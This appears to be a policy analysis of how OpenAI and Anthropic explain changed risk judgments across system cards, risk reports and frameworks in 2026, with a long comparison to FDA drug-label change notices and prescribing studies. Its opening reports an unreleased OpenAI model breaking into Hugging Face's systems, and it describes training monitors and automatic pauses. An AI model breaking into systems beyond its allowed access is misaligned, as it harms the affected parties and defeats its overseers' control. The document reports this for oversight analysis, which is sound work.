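OpenAI's next framework will show whether the company has learned from the reception of the last one. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Early evidence on Astra had made the rewrite more urgent, as had the Hugging Face incident, in which another of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company stressed that the rewrite was part of a broader tightening of its standards.

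In its own post that day, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but it did not provide a draft or a date.

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework, so there is no revision account to assess. On 1 September, OpenAI still linked the framework's name to the announcement of version 2, and in November it was still rating models on the familiar scale. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These ratings aren't conclusive, because a rewrite could keep the same levels.

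OpenAI has been describing changes to its safety practices in separate posts. In August it announced that it now required monitoring whenever it trained or tested models of a certain capability using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and gave them tools. If the monitors raised a highest-priority alarm, staff had 30 minutes to show it was false before they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

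On 18 November, OpenAI published another account of its practices, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a research model that reaches the internet now triggers an automatic pause. OpenAI also requires models to pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and again before public release.

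These practices look stricter than those in the April 2025 framework, and OpenAI deserves credit for describing them. But it is unclear which are lasting commitments and which are responses to a particular incident. The 30-minute rule, for example, was part of what the company called its "current implementation". If the rule disappears from a later post, readers won't know whether OpenAI has broken a commitment, replaced the rule with the automatic pause or simply stopped mentioning it.

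If OpenAI compares its next framework only with version 2, every practice it adopted in between will look like a new commitment, even if the new text is weaker than what the company announced in its August or November posts. A useful account would also compare the new framework with those posts and state whether OpenAI has kept, changed or dropped each practice.

Readers may also need help with the framework's older history. In 2025, OpenAI materially changed 32 of the original 41 commitments. Sixteen months later, an Axios report on the framework's future left out that revision and described most of the current framework as dating back to 2023. The basic idea of High and Critical thresholds does date back that far.

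## Explaining a changed risk judgment from one system card to the next

When a developer revises a framework, the new text replaces the old one, so every difference between them is a change to the policy. A new system card, by contrast, describes a different model, so the earlier card can still be accurate. Most of the scores and much of the text will naturally differ between the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example. A redline would mark almost every page without showing which differences matter.

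Zhu excluded system cards from *Silent Revision* because each card reports on a single point in time. Nobody appears to have measured how often developers explain a changed risk judgment from one card to the next, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

What readers can compare is the risk judgment. A developer's view on whether its models have reached a threshold can change for four reasons:

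- The model changed. It can do more than the last one, or behaves differently. Most readers will assume this is the reason.
- The test changed. Developers drop, add and rebuild tests, and run old ones in new ways. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Adding those techniques could raise the score of an unchanged model.
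- The developer redefined the threshold.
- The standard of proof changed. A developer can ask whether a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability, whether it probably has the ability, or whether anyone can rule it out. The same test results can give a different answer to each question.

These reasons can cancel out, so an unchanged judgment may need explaining too. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 risk report concluded that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to such people but do not meet the new threshold. The same models could easily have met the old one.

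There is a case for the new wording, since many tools give some help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead sets the threshold at a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whose scarcity is currently the main obstacle to such weapons. But anyone who saw only "threshold not met" in two successive documents would think nothing had changed.

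Judgments about overall risk also depend on the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), an outside reader's summary, notes that Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons got worse in retrospect, after the company discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. None of the four reasons covers this case, because Anthropic had learned that a safeguard had been weaker than it thought.

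### Anthropic and AI that speeds up AI research

In 2026, all four kinds of change have affected Anthropic's judgment on whether AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. Until February, the relevant threshold was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work at the company. Anthropic wrote in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult", but it still determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

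The models were improving, but most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had also saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that further progress would hardly show. Its February risk report therefore relied on other evidence, including an internal survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

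Anthropic had doubts about its judgment, so it stopped relying on that judgment alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. This was a sensible precaution, because the report met some of the requirements that would have applied if the model had crossed the threshold.

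Someone who read only the Opus 4.6 card could tell that Anthropic was unsure, but not that it had been just as worried about the previous model. Anthropic made that connection on its policy page, where it cited both cards.

#### A different threshold, then a clearer one

Anthropic published its determination on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped AI R&D-4 and kept only a higher threshold. A complete rewrite takes longer than two weeks to prepare, so the difficulty of judging Opus 4.6 probably doesn't fully explain the change. But Anthropic no longer had to decide whether a model had reached AI R&D-4. If a later card states that a model is below "the AI R&D threshold", readers need to know that this is no longer the threshold Opus 4.6 was judged against.

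In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic tied the new threshold to the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 includes an example that shows how different the two are. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and better methods make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two years of progress into one would then require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in that year.

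If researchers became twice as productive, and this doubled the pace at which methods improve, methods would give a ninefold gain in a year instead of a threefold one. With computing power still growing only threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore make overall progress only 50% faster.

The choice soon mattered in practice. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, and all of them gave an increase of more than two times.

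One of these, the Cobb-Douglas model, treats research as a mix of coding and other work:

output = (coding)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may be too generous if AI writes longer programs for the same job. On the other hand, it assumes that AI helps only with coding.

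If Anthropic had chosen the productivity reading, it might well have had to declare the threshold met by the summer, which it did not have to do under the reading it chose. Anthropic disclosed the choice in April, but a reader who saw only the August judgment would not know how much that judgment depended on it.

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt mainly with other matters. Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. A model, or the company's models together, can now meet the threshold in either of two ways.

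Under one criterion, substitution, the models would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The other is dramatic acceleration, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

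Two of these conditions set a standard of proof as well as a level of danger. Automation need only be a "plausible" cause, and the word "expect", which turned out to matter most, lets Anthropic rely on its expectations instead of waiting for measurements.

#### The August report and the private version

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. Anthropic concluded that this had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

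A reader of this report could identify two of the four reasons fairly easily, because Anthropic included a section on the updated threshold and acknowledged that some tests were saturated. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who had initially been sceptical of such reports, thought that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to.

Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, which readers could not see. METR had access to that version, and in November *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared it with the public one. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

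According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

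Anthropic's public sentence is defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of an acceleration of 1.2, and readers would react very differently to 1.2 than to 1.97.

Both versions of the report covered the same models, tests and threshold, but Anthropic expressed its uncertainty differently in each. In the public version it gave the answer it thought more likely, while in the private one it also acknowledged what it could not rule out. Nobody could have discovered this by comparing public documents, however carefully the company had archived them.

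#### Why "twice as fast" did not settle the question

METR also published a broader study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also led with the doubling.

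The numbers do not clearly show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

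The size of the acceleration depends on the baseline too. METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold also requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for 0.18. Progress without AI would then be 1.18 times the old rate, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that.

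This rough arithmetic rests on a guess that METR itself called substantially uncertain. Still, it shows that a developer could progress twice as fast as before without meeting a threshold that excludes the effect of extra computing power. A journalist would need to know the baseline as well as the headline number to tell whether a reported speedup meets the threshold.

Most of the evidence that would help is not public. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

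#### Met, on expected progress

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in the second amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions of the relevant paragraph.

In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had happened in the past and that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".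 It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But a customer who read only the card would conclude that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

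The standard of proof best explains the change between August and November. The wording of the threshold had apparently not changed since July, and it already allowed Anthropic to rely on expected progress. The public debate in August was about how much acceleration had already happened, while Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected to happen next.

The newer models may also have contributed by leading Anthropic to forecast faster progress. The filing shows that expectations were decisive, but not whether Anthropic had started to give its forecasts more weight or had changed the forecasts themselves. The company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could not provide these details because the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

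Relying on expectations is reasonable in principle. Much of the evidence on acceleration comes late, since a new model's scores reflect research that people and AI systems did months earlier, and a company that waited for a clear trend might take precautions too late. Relying on expectations is also more cautious, because it led Anthropic to declare the threshold met earlier than it might have otherwise. However, outsiders with access can check a measurement, while they can judge a forecast only by the reasons given for it.

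Anthropic published the change in a place that made it harder to notice. When Zinner wrote on 12 November, the determination did not appear to be in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry concerned the August report. Anyone following the judgment through system cards and risk reports would have missed it. Anthropic had written in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned to publish more on acceleration soon, but that gave readers reason to expect further evidence, not a different conclusion the next day.

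### OpenAI's Astra, from "may meet" to "meets"

OpenAI explained a change in its judgment of Astra more clearly. On 7 August 2026, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity abilities, and it stated the threshold in full. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI added that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

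The first post therefore gave readers the old judgment, the new doubt and the definition to compare them with. OpenAI called its evaluations preliminary, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability.

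On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold and referred back to its determination of 7 August. On 1 September, it opened its next post by citing its "earlier assessment that Astra might reach" the Critical level, then said it now believed Astra met the threshold. It repeated the threshold's definition, which had not changed in substance, and described the evidence it had gathered between the two posts. Someone who read only the September post would know what the earlier judgment was, that it had changed, and broadly why.

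That evidence included expert assessments in which Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a well-defended browser when it opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) followed the same sequence, mentioning the August warning when it reported the designation.

OpenAI's account has some weaknesses. OpenAI did not state explicitly which of the two conditions Astra met, though its summary matches the one about unknown flaws. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but the post describes expert tests in detail for only one browser and one operating system, so a sceptic could ask how many others OpenAI tried. At one point in August, OpenAI also wrote that it had "determined" that Astra may have Critical abilities, which a hurried reader could mistake for a final decision.

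OpenAI also had an easier job than Anthropic. It was dealing with one model over less than four weeks, under a threshold that stayed the same, whereas Anthropic was judging a trend across many models while rewriting the threshold. But Anthropic could still have copied the simplest part of OpenAI's approach, publishing each judgment in a dated post that referred back to the previous one.

### Tests that developers dropped or replaced

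When a developer stops using a test as evidence, its commitments usually stay the same, so even a perfect changelog for the framework might not mention the change. Developers often have good reasons for replacing a test, and three cases show how much readers can learn from those reasons.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen the test's questions or answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

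OpenAI reported Astra's result on the old test and ran both Astra and Sol on the new one, where Astra did much better while producing far less text. This is close to ideal, because Astra's perfect score on the old test could have come from contamination, but the comparison on newer flaws shows that Astra was more capable than Sol, the previous model. If OpenAI had published only Astra's result on the new test, readers could not have told whether the model was better or the test was easier.

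Anthropic's 2024 change to its autonomy tests is harder to assess. Its first policy specified placeholder tasks meant to represent work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic replaced them because it believed other tasks measured this ability better. That is a legitimate reason, and the company disclosed the change when it reviewed its own compliance. But the disclosure did not compare the old and new tasks, so a reader could not tell whether the switch had affected the result.

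In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to provide the safety margin its policy called for, which was supposed to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict the effects of such an increase confidently. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead, so it had accepted weaker evidence more than it had replaced a test.

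In the third case, Anthropic moved away from task-based tests of AI research because they had saturated. Once every new model scores near the maximum, readers learn almost nothing from the results. The company turned to surveys and measures of its overall progress, which can still register improvements but leave more room for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI research abilities were also getting harder to measure in METR's evaluations of public models.

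Developers therefore often need to replace a saturated test. But as a result, a judgment such as "not met" can rest on measurements in one card and largely on opinion in the next. Developers should tell readers when that happens, even if the judgment hasn't changed.

### A bridge between two judgments

All this information can fit in a short table at the front of a system card or risk report. Each row covers one threshold and lists the previous judgment, the present one, which of the four reasons applies, the evidence, and how the new model does under the old test or threshold.

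The last entry matters most because, without that comparison, the developer's explanation for a changed result is unsupported. Finding out why a result changed requires varying one thing at a time. If a new model crosses the old threshold on the old test, the model has probably changed, but if it crosses only the new threshold, the redefinition made the difference.

The row below covers Anthropic's judgment on AI research between August and November 2026. Anthropic did not publish such a table, so the row is based only on information that Anthropic and METR made public.

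| Previous judgment | Present judgment | What moved | Evidence | Result under the old test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not met. Research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (risk report of 14 August, models up to 15 July) | Met by the company, on expected progress (filing of 10 November) | Mainly the standard of proof, from measured to expected progress. Newer models may have contributed. No known change to the threshold | Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its forecasts, which it has not published in full. METR separately estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Not stated for measured progress alone. Anthropic judged on 9 November that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but was uncertain |

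The last cell shows that a result for measured progress is still missing. Anthropic based its determination on expectations, which does not mean measured progress had fallen short. It could have written "not met", "met" or "cannot tell" there without revealing anything about its methods.

Comparing this judgment with February's would require another entry, because the AI R&D-4 threshold no longer exists. Readers who remember the judgment on Opus 4.6 would want to know whether Mythos 5.2 can do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's current threshold does not require an answer, but the company could still give one in the first card after a threshold changes, so that readers could see whether the new model would have met the old threshold.

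The same entry for the novel weapons threshold would have been uncomfortable for Anthropic to write but very useful. Anthropic would have had to state whether models that "may provide significant uplift" met the old wording, which covered models that could "significantly help". It could then have explained why it thought the new wording described the danger better.

Running old tests on a new model takes time, and some of the results would mislead. A contaminated test can make a model look better than it is, and a saturated one can make two very different models look the same. In those cases the developer can run the previous model on the new test, as OpenAI did with Sol. If neither comparison is possible, the entry should read "not run", with the reason. A developer that can't publish its evidence for security or competitive reasons can at least name the kind of evidence it is withholding,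 as METR did in its assessment.

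## How drug labels flag changes and whether prescribers respond

For years, drug manufacturers in the United States have had to list recent changes at the front of their labels, which are long documents for doctors and pharmacists. A developer could similarly list changed judgments at the front of a system card. Researchers can test whether readers acted on a label change by counting prescriptions before and after it. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on a safety framework or a system card.

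The results suggest that marking a change on a drug label is often not enough to change prescribing. Prescribing has changed most when someone restricted the drug or wrote to doctors directly, or when there was a lot of publicity.

### How a US label lists its changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created the current format for prescription drug labels in *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), a Federal Register rule. A label in this format has a summary called Highlights, a table of contents and the full prescribing information. *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2013), FDA's guidance for manufacturers, explains that Highlights should give the information that practitioners look up most often and consider most important. Highlights must fit on half a page, and each summary in it must give the number of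 the section with the details.

Highlights includes a list headed "Recent Major Changes". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), manufacturers must use it for substantive changes to five sections:

- Boxed Warning, which covers the most serious risks
- Indications and Usage, which covers what the drug is for
- Dosage and Administration
- Contraindications, the situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit
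- Warnings and Precautions

They must leave out changes to any other section, corrected typos, and changes made only to convert an old label to the new format.

Each entry gives the section's heading and number and the month and year of the change, as in the guidance's example "Indications and Usage, Hypertension (1.2) 6/2011". An entry stays on the list for at least a year, and the manufacturer must remove it at the first reprinting after that. In the full text, the manufacturer puts a vertical line in the left margin beside the new or modified wording. A doctor can therefore go from the list to the right section and find the changed passage without reading the whole label.

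A doctor can't tell from the entry what changed, though. In FDA's example, the manufacturer added hypertension as an approved use in March 2011 and a limitation on that use in June. The list shows only the newest date for each subsection, so a single entry covers both the new use and the restriction on it. The margin line marks the new wording but doesn't show what it replaced.

Under the standard Zhu applied to AI developers, such an entry is only a partial announcement, so a label with a complete list could have a silent revision rate of 100% on the strict count and zero on the lenient one. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a doctor about to prescribe a drug needs the correct dose more than its history. Someone auditing an AI company, however, needs to know what the company used to promise.

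If listing several changed subsections would push Highlights past the half-page limit, the manufacturer lists only the main heading with the latest date. FDA accepts this because the margin lines still mark each change.

The system handles deletions worst, because a manufacturer can't draw a line beside text that is no longer there. FDA calls complete deletions unusual. It asks manufacturers to propose wording that identifies the deletion in both the list and the full text, and it decides each case itself. Developers drop commitments from safety frameworks quite often, so from the start they would need a standard way to show deletions.

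### Boxed warnings, letters and the European system

FDA can require a manufacturer to put a warning in a box, particularly if the risk may lead to death or serious injury. The summary of the box in Highlights is limited to 20 lines. The box shows that a risk is serious but doesn't show whether the warning is new.

FDA also has a public database of safety-related label changes going back to 2016. Readers can use it to find changes that have dropped off the one-year list, but they have to look for them. To reach people who don't, manufacturers send letters to health professionals, and FDA issues public safety communications.

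In the European Union, an inverted black triangle in a medicine's product information means that the medicine is under "additional monitoring". *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* explains that the European Medicines Agency uses this term for medicines that regulators watch more intensively, many of which are new. The triangle does not mark changes to the text, although it is easy to mistake for a symbol that does. A medicine can have the triangle for years while its text stays the same, and a warning can be removed from a medicine that never had one.

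When the European agency's safety committee recommends new wording after investigating a possible side effect, the agency publishes extracts with additions underlined and deletions struck through. Unlike the American margin line, these extracts show the deleted words. But they are separate documents, and a doctor who opens the current product information will normally see clean text.

### Cisapride's boxed warning and letter

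Cisapride, a heartburn drug that went on sale in the United States in 1993, could cause life-threatening heart rhythm problems in some patients, including those who took certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, or had certain illnesses. In June 1998, the FDA added these risks to the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer sent health professionals a letter about them.

In a 2000 study in JAMA, Walter Smalley and colleagues used records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes) to compare cisapride use in the year before this action with the year after it. The share of users who had a condition or another prescription that made the drug unsafe for them fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third.

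After the most prominent kind of warning and a direct letter, the share of cisapride users who were at risk fell by only about two percentage points at each site. Because the study measured this share, it could miss a general decline in prescribing. If doctors had cut prescriptions for high-risk and low-risk patients at the same rate, fewer people would have been in danger, but the share would have stayed the same. Still, the warning named specific groups of patients, and it largely failed to reduce their share of users.

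A separate American study, summarised in Worst Pills, Best Pills, looked only at dangerous drug combinations. After cisapride's label began to warn against these combinations, 38,757 patients received 131,485 prescriptions for the drug. Of those prescriptions, 4,414 (3.4%) overlapped with a drug that the label warned against. In half of those cases the same doctor had prescribed both drugs, so poor communication between doctors can't have been the only problem.

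The plan to end sales of cisapride became public on 23 March 2000 and was based on 80 reported deaths from heart rhythm problems. In its *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)*, Public Citizen counted 23 more deaths in reports from that year. Such reports don't prove that the drug caused a particular death, but they help explain why FDA did not rely on the warning alone.

### What letters, bulletins and restrictions add

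Cisapride is a bad case, but not the only one. *Impact of FDA drug risk communications on health care utilization* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings and found that some warnings had immediate, strong effects, while many had delayed effects or none.

Two later studies give average figures. *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed data from 40 studies of 25 British communications to estimate how far prescribing in the following 12 months departed from the earlier trend. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) examined 24 advisories from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US. It compared drug use after each advisory with use in a country that had not issued a similar one at the time or, failing that, with use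 in an earlier period. The table gives their main results.

| What prescribers received | Average change in use of the drug | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory with no advice on dose | −6% | Morrow and colleagues |
| A message to "be aware" of a risk, with no specific recommendation | −11% | Weatherburn and colleagues |
| An article in a drug bulletin | −13% | Weatherburn and colleagues |
| A restriction or change in the drug's approved uses | −34% | Weatherburn and colleagues |
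| A letter sent directly to health professionals | −47% | Weatherburn and colleagues |
| Withdrawal of the drug | −78% | Weatherburn and colleagues |

The gap between letters and bulletins is the best evidence here for notifying readers of a change instead of waiting for them to find it. The two confidence intervals don't overlap (27% to 68% for letters and 6% to 20% for bulletins). But this wasn't an experiment, and regulators are probably more likely to send letters about serious risks. A letter may also announce a restriction or a withdrawal. Some of the 47% is therefore due to the content of the letters rather than to their delivery.

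Morrow and colleagues got a smaller figure partly because they tried to isolate the advisory's effect. They excluded cases where something else, such as a second advisory, might have affected prescribing within six months. They also chose advisories by fixed rules, whereas a review of published studies can over-represent warnings that had a striking effect. Their 95% confidence interval runs from −11% to −1%, so the average effect could be very small. Four advisories about doses had no statistically significant effect. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a letter about the bladder drug mirabegron, also notes that studies in the wider literature with stronger designs tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

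None of these figures measures the effect of the label alone. Nobody appears to have measured what the Recent Major Changes list or the margin line adds, or to have published a controlled test of whether Highlights helps doctors notice a change. Warnings usually go out through several channels at once. *Use of cisapride with contraindicated drugs* describes how, in the Netherlands, cisapride's warnings went into a letter, the package insert and the software that pharmacies use to check new prescriptions. It would be hard to tell which of the three caused any improvement in prescribing. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice*, a review of 50 articles, concluded that none of them could rule out other causes.

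Prescription data also show only indirectly whether prescribers noticed a warning. A doctor who reads the warning, weighs it and prescribes the drug anyway looks the same in the data as one who never saw it. Goedecke (2018) reviewed 153 studies of regulatory action and found that 55% measured changes in drug use, while only 18% looked at knowledge, behaviour or changes in clinical practice.

#### Whether to tell readers what to do

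The evidence is divided on whether a warning should tell doctors what to do. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* examined two warnings in Scotland, from 2004 and 2009, about giving antipsychotics to older people with dementia. The evidence that the warning reduced prescribing was much stronger for 2004 than for 2009. The researchers thought this was consistent with differences in how regulators had designed and distributed the two warnings, and with earlier American research in which clear instructions worked better.

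Morrow and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing advisories that gave explicit prescribing advice with those that didn't, and found no significant difference. The comparison was not planned in advance and involved only 20 advisories, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better wording will solve the problem.

Doctors may also take in a warning's main message but miss the details. Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues studied warnings that a diabetes drug might cause bladder cancer, which identified groups at particular risk, in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*. Use of the drug fell substantially in both countries, but not selectively in those groups. Some patients at low risk may have lost a useful drug, while others at higher risk kept taking it.

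*Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary of the review by Dusetzina and colleagues, describes similar spillovers, in which use fell modestly among people not at risk. *Impact of EU regulatory label changes for diclofenac*, by contrast, reports that some patients continued to receive this painkiller after the label excluded them, although new use among people with certain heart and circulation problems fell immediately in four countries.

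#### Making the risky choice harder

Two Spanish studies of immediate-release fentanyl, a powerful opioid, show that restrictions can reduce prescribing when a warning does not. Doctors in Valencia were prescribing the drug for non-cancer pain, an unapproved use. According to *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, these prescriptions rose after a national safety warning. A regional programme that made such prescribing harder produced a steadier fall, but prescriptions began to rise again soon after it ended.

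*Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* reports that the first alert in Tenerife had a limited effect over the following year, but that stricter measures in April 2019 and July 2021 had immediate and substantial effects.

A milder approach is to show the warning when a doctor makes the decision. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, a national survey of Irish doctors and pharmacists, recommends putting alerts into patients' electronic records and clarifying who is responsible for acting on a safety letter. When a letter reaches a hospital specialist, a family doctor and a pharmacist, each can easily assume that one of the others will deal with it.

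### Warning fatigue

More alerts would not always help, because people may pay less attention to each one as the number grows. FDA's labeling rules limit this warning fatigue. Manufacturers can't list typo corrections under Recent Major Changes, keep old entries there indefinitely or let Highlights take up several pages. FDA also asks them to delete the "laundry list" of side effects that the drug probably didn't cause and to drop contraindications based on purely theoretical risks.

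These are sensible precautions, but the prescribing studies offer little evidence on how many warnings are too many. The Tenerife researchers noted that the effect of an alert tends to fade and that regulators sometimes have to repeat the alert. Fatigue is one possible reason. Doctors might also forget the warning, or new doctors might never have received it, and in those cases a reminder would help.

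The risk of alert fatigue is a good reason to separate material changes from the rest in AI documents. An alert like ConductAtlas's count of 251 modified sentences, nearly all trivial, gives readers a reason to ignore the next one. A developer can keep a complete redline for auditors and give everyone else a short list of the material changes.

### When a warning is loosened

Most research on drug warnings concerns new risks rather than removed warnings. Removing a warning is the closest parallel to weakening a commitment, because in both cases people who rely on the old text may be acting on something that no longer applies.

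#### Varenicline

FDA approved varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, in 2006. In November 2007 it warned about reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. In June 2016 a large randomised trial called EAGLES found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

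*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) tracked how many patients received varenicline each quarter through the US veterans' health system.

| Period | Patients per quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Year after the February 2008 advisory | 32,581 to 10,182 | −69% |
| Year after the July 2009 boxed warning | 10,980 to 8,946 | −19% |
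| Year after the June 2016 trial, including the removal of the box | 9,251 to 13,199 | +43% |

About four-fifths of the total decline in use had happened by the time FDA added the boxed warning in mid-2009. Use reached its lowest point, 5,990 patients a quarter, in early 2014. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* attributes a 76% drop in national prescriptions between late 2007 and early 2014 to the boxed warning, but the warning can't explain the part of the drop that came before it.

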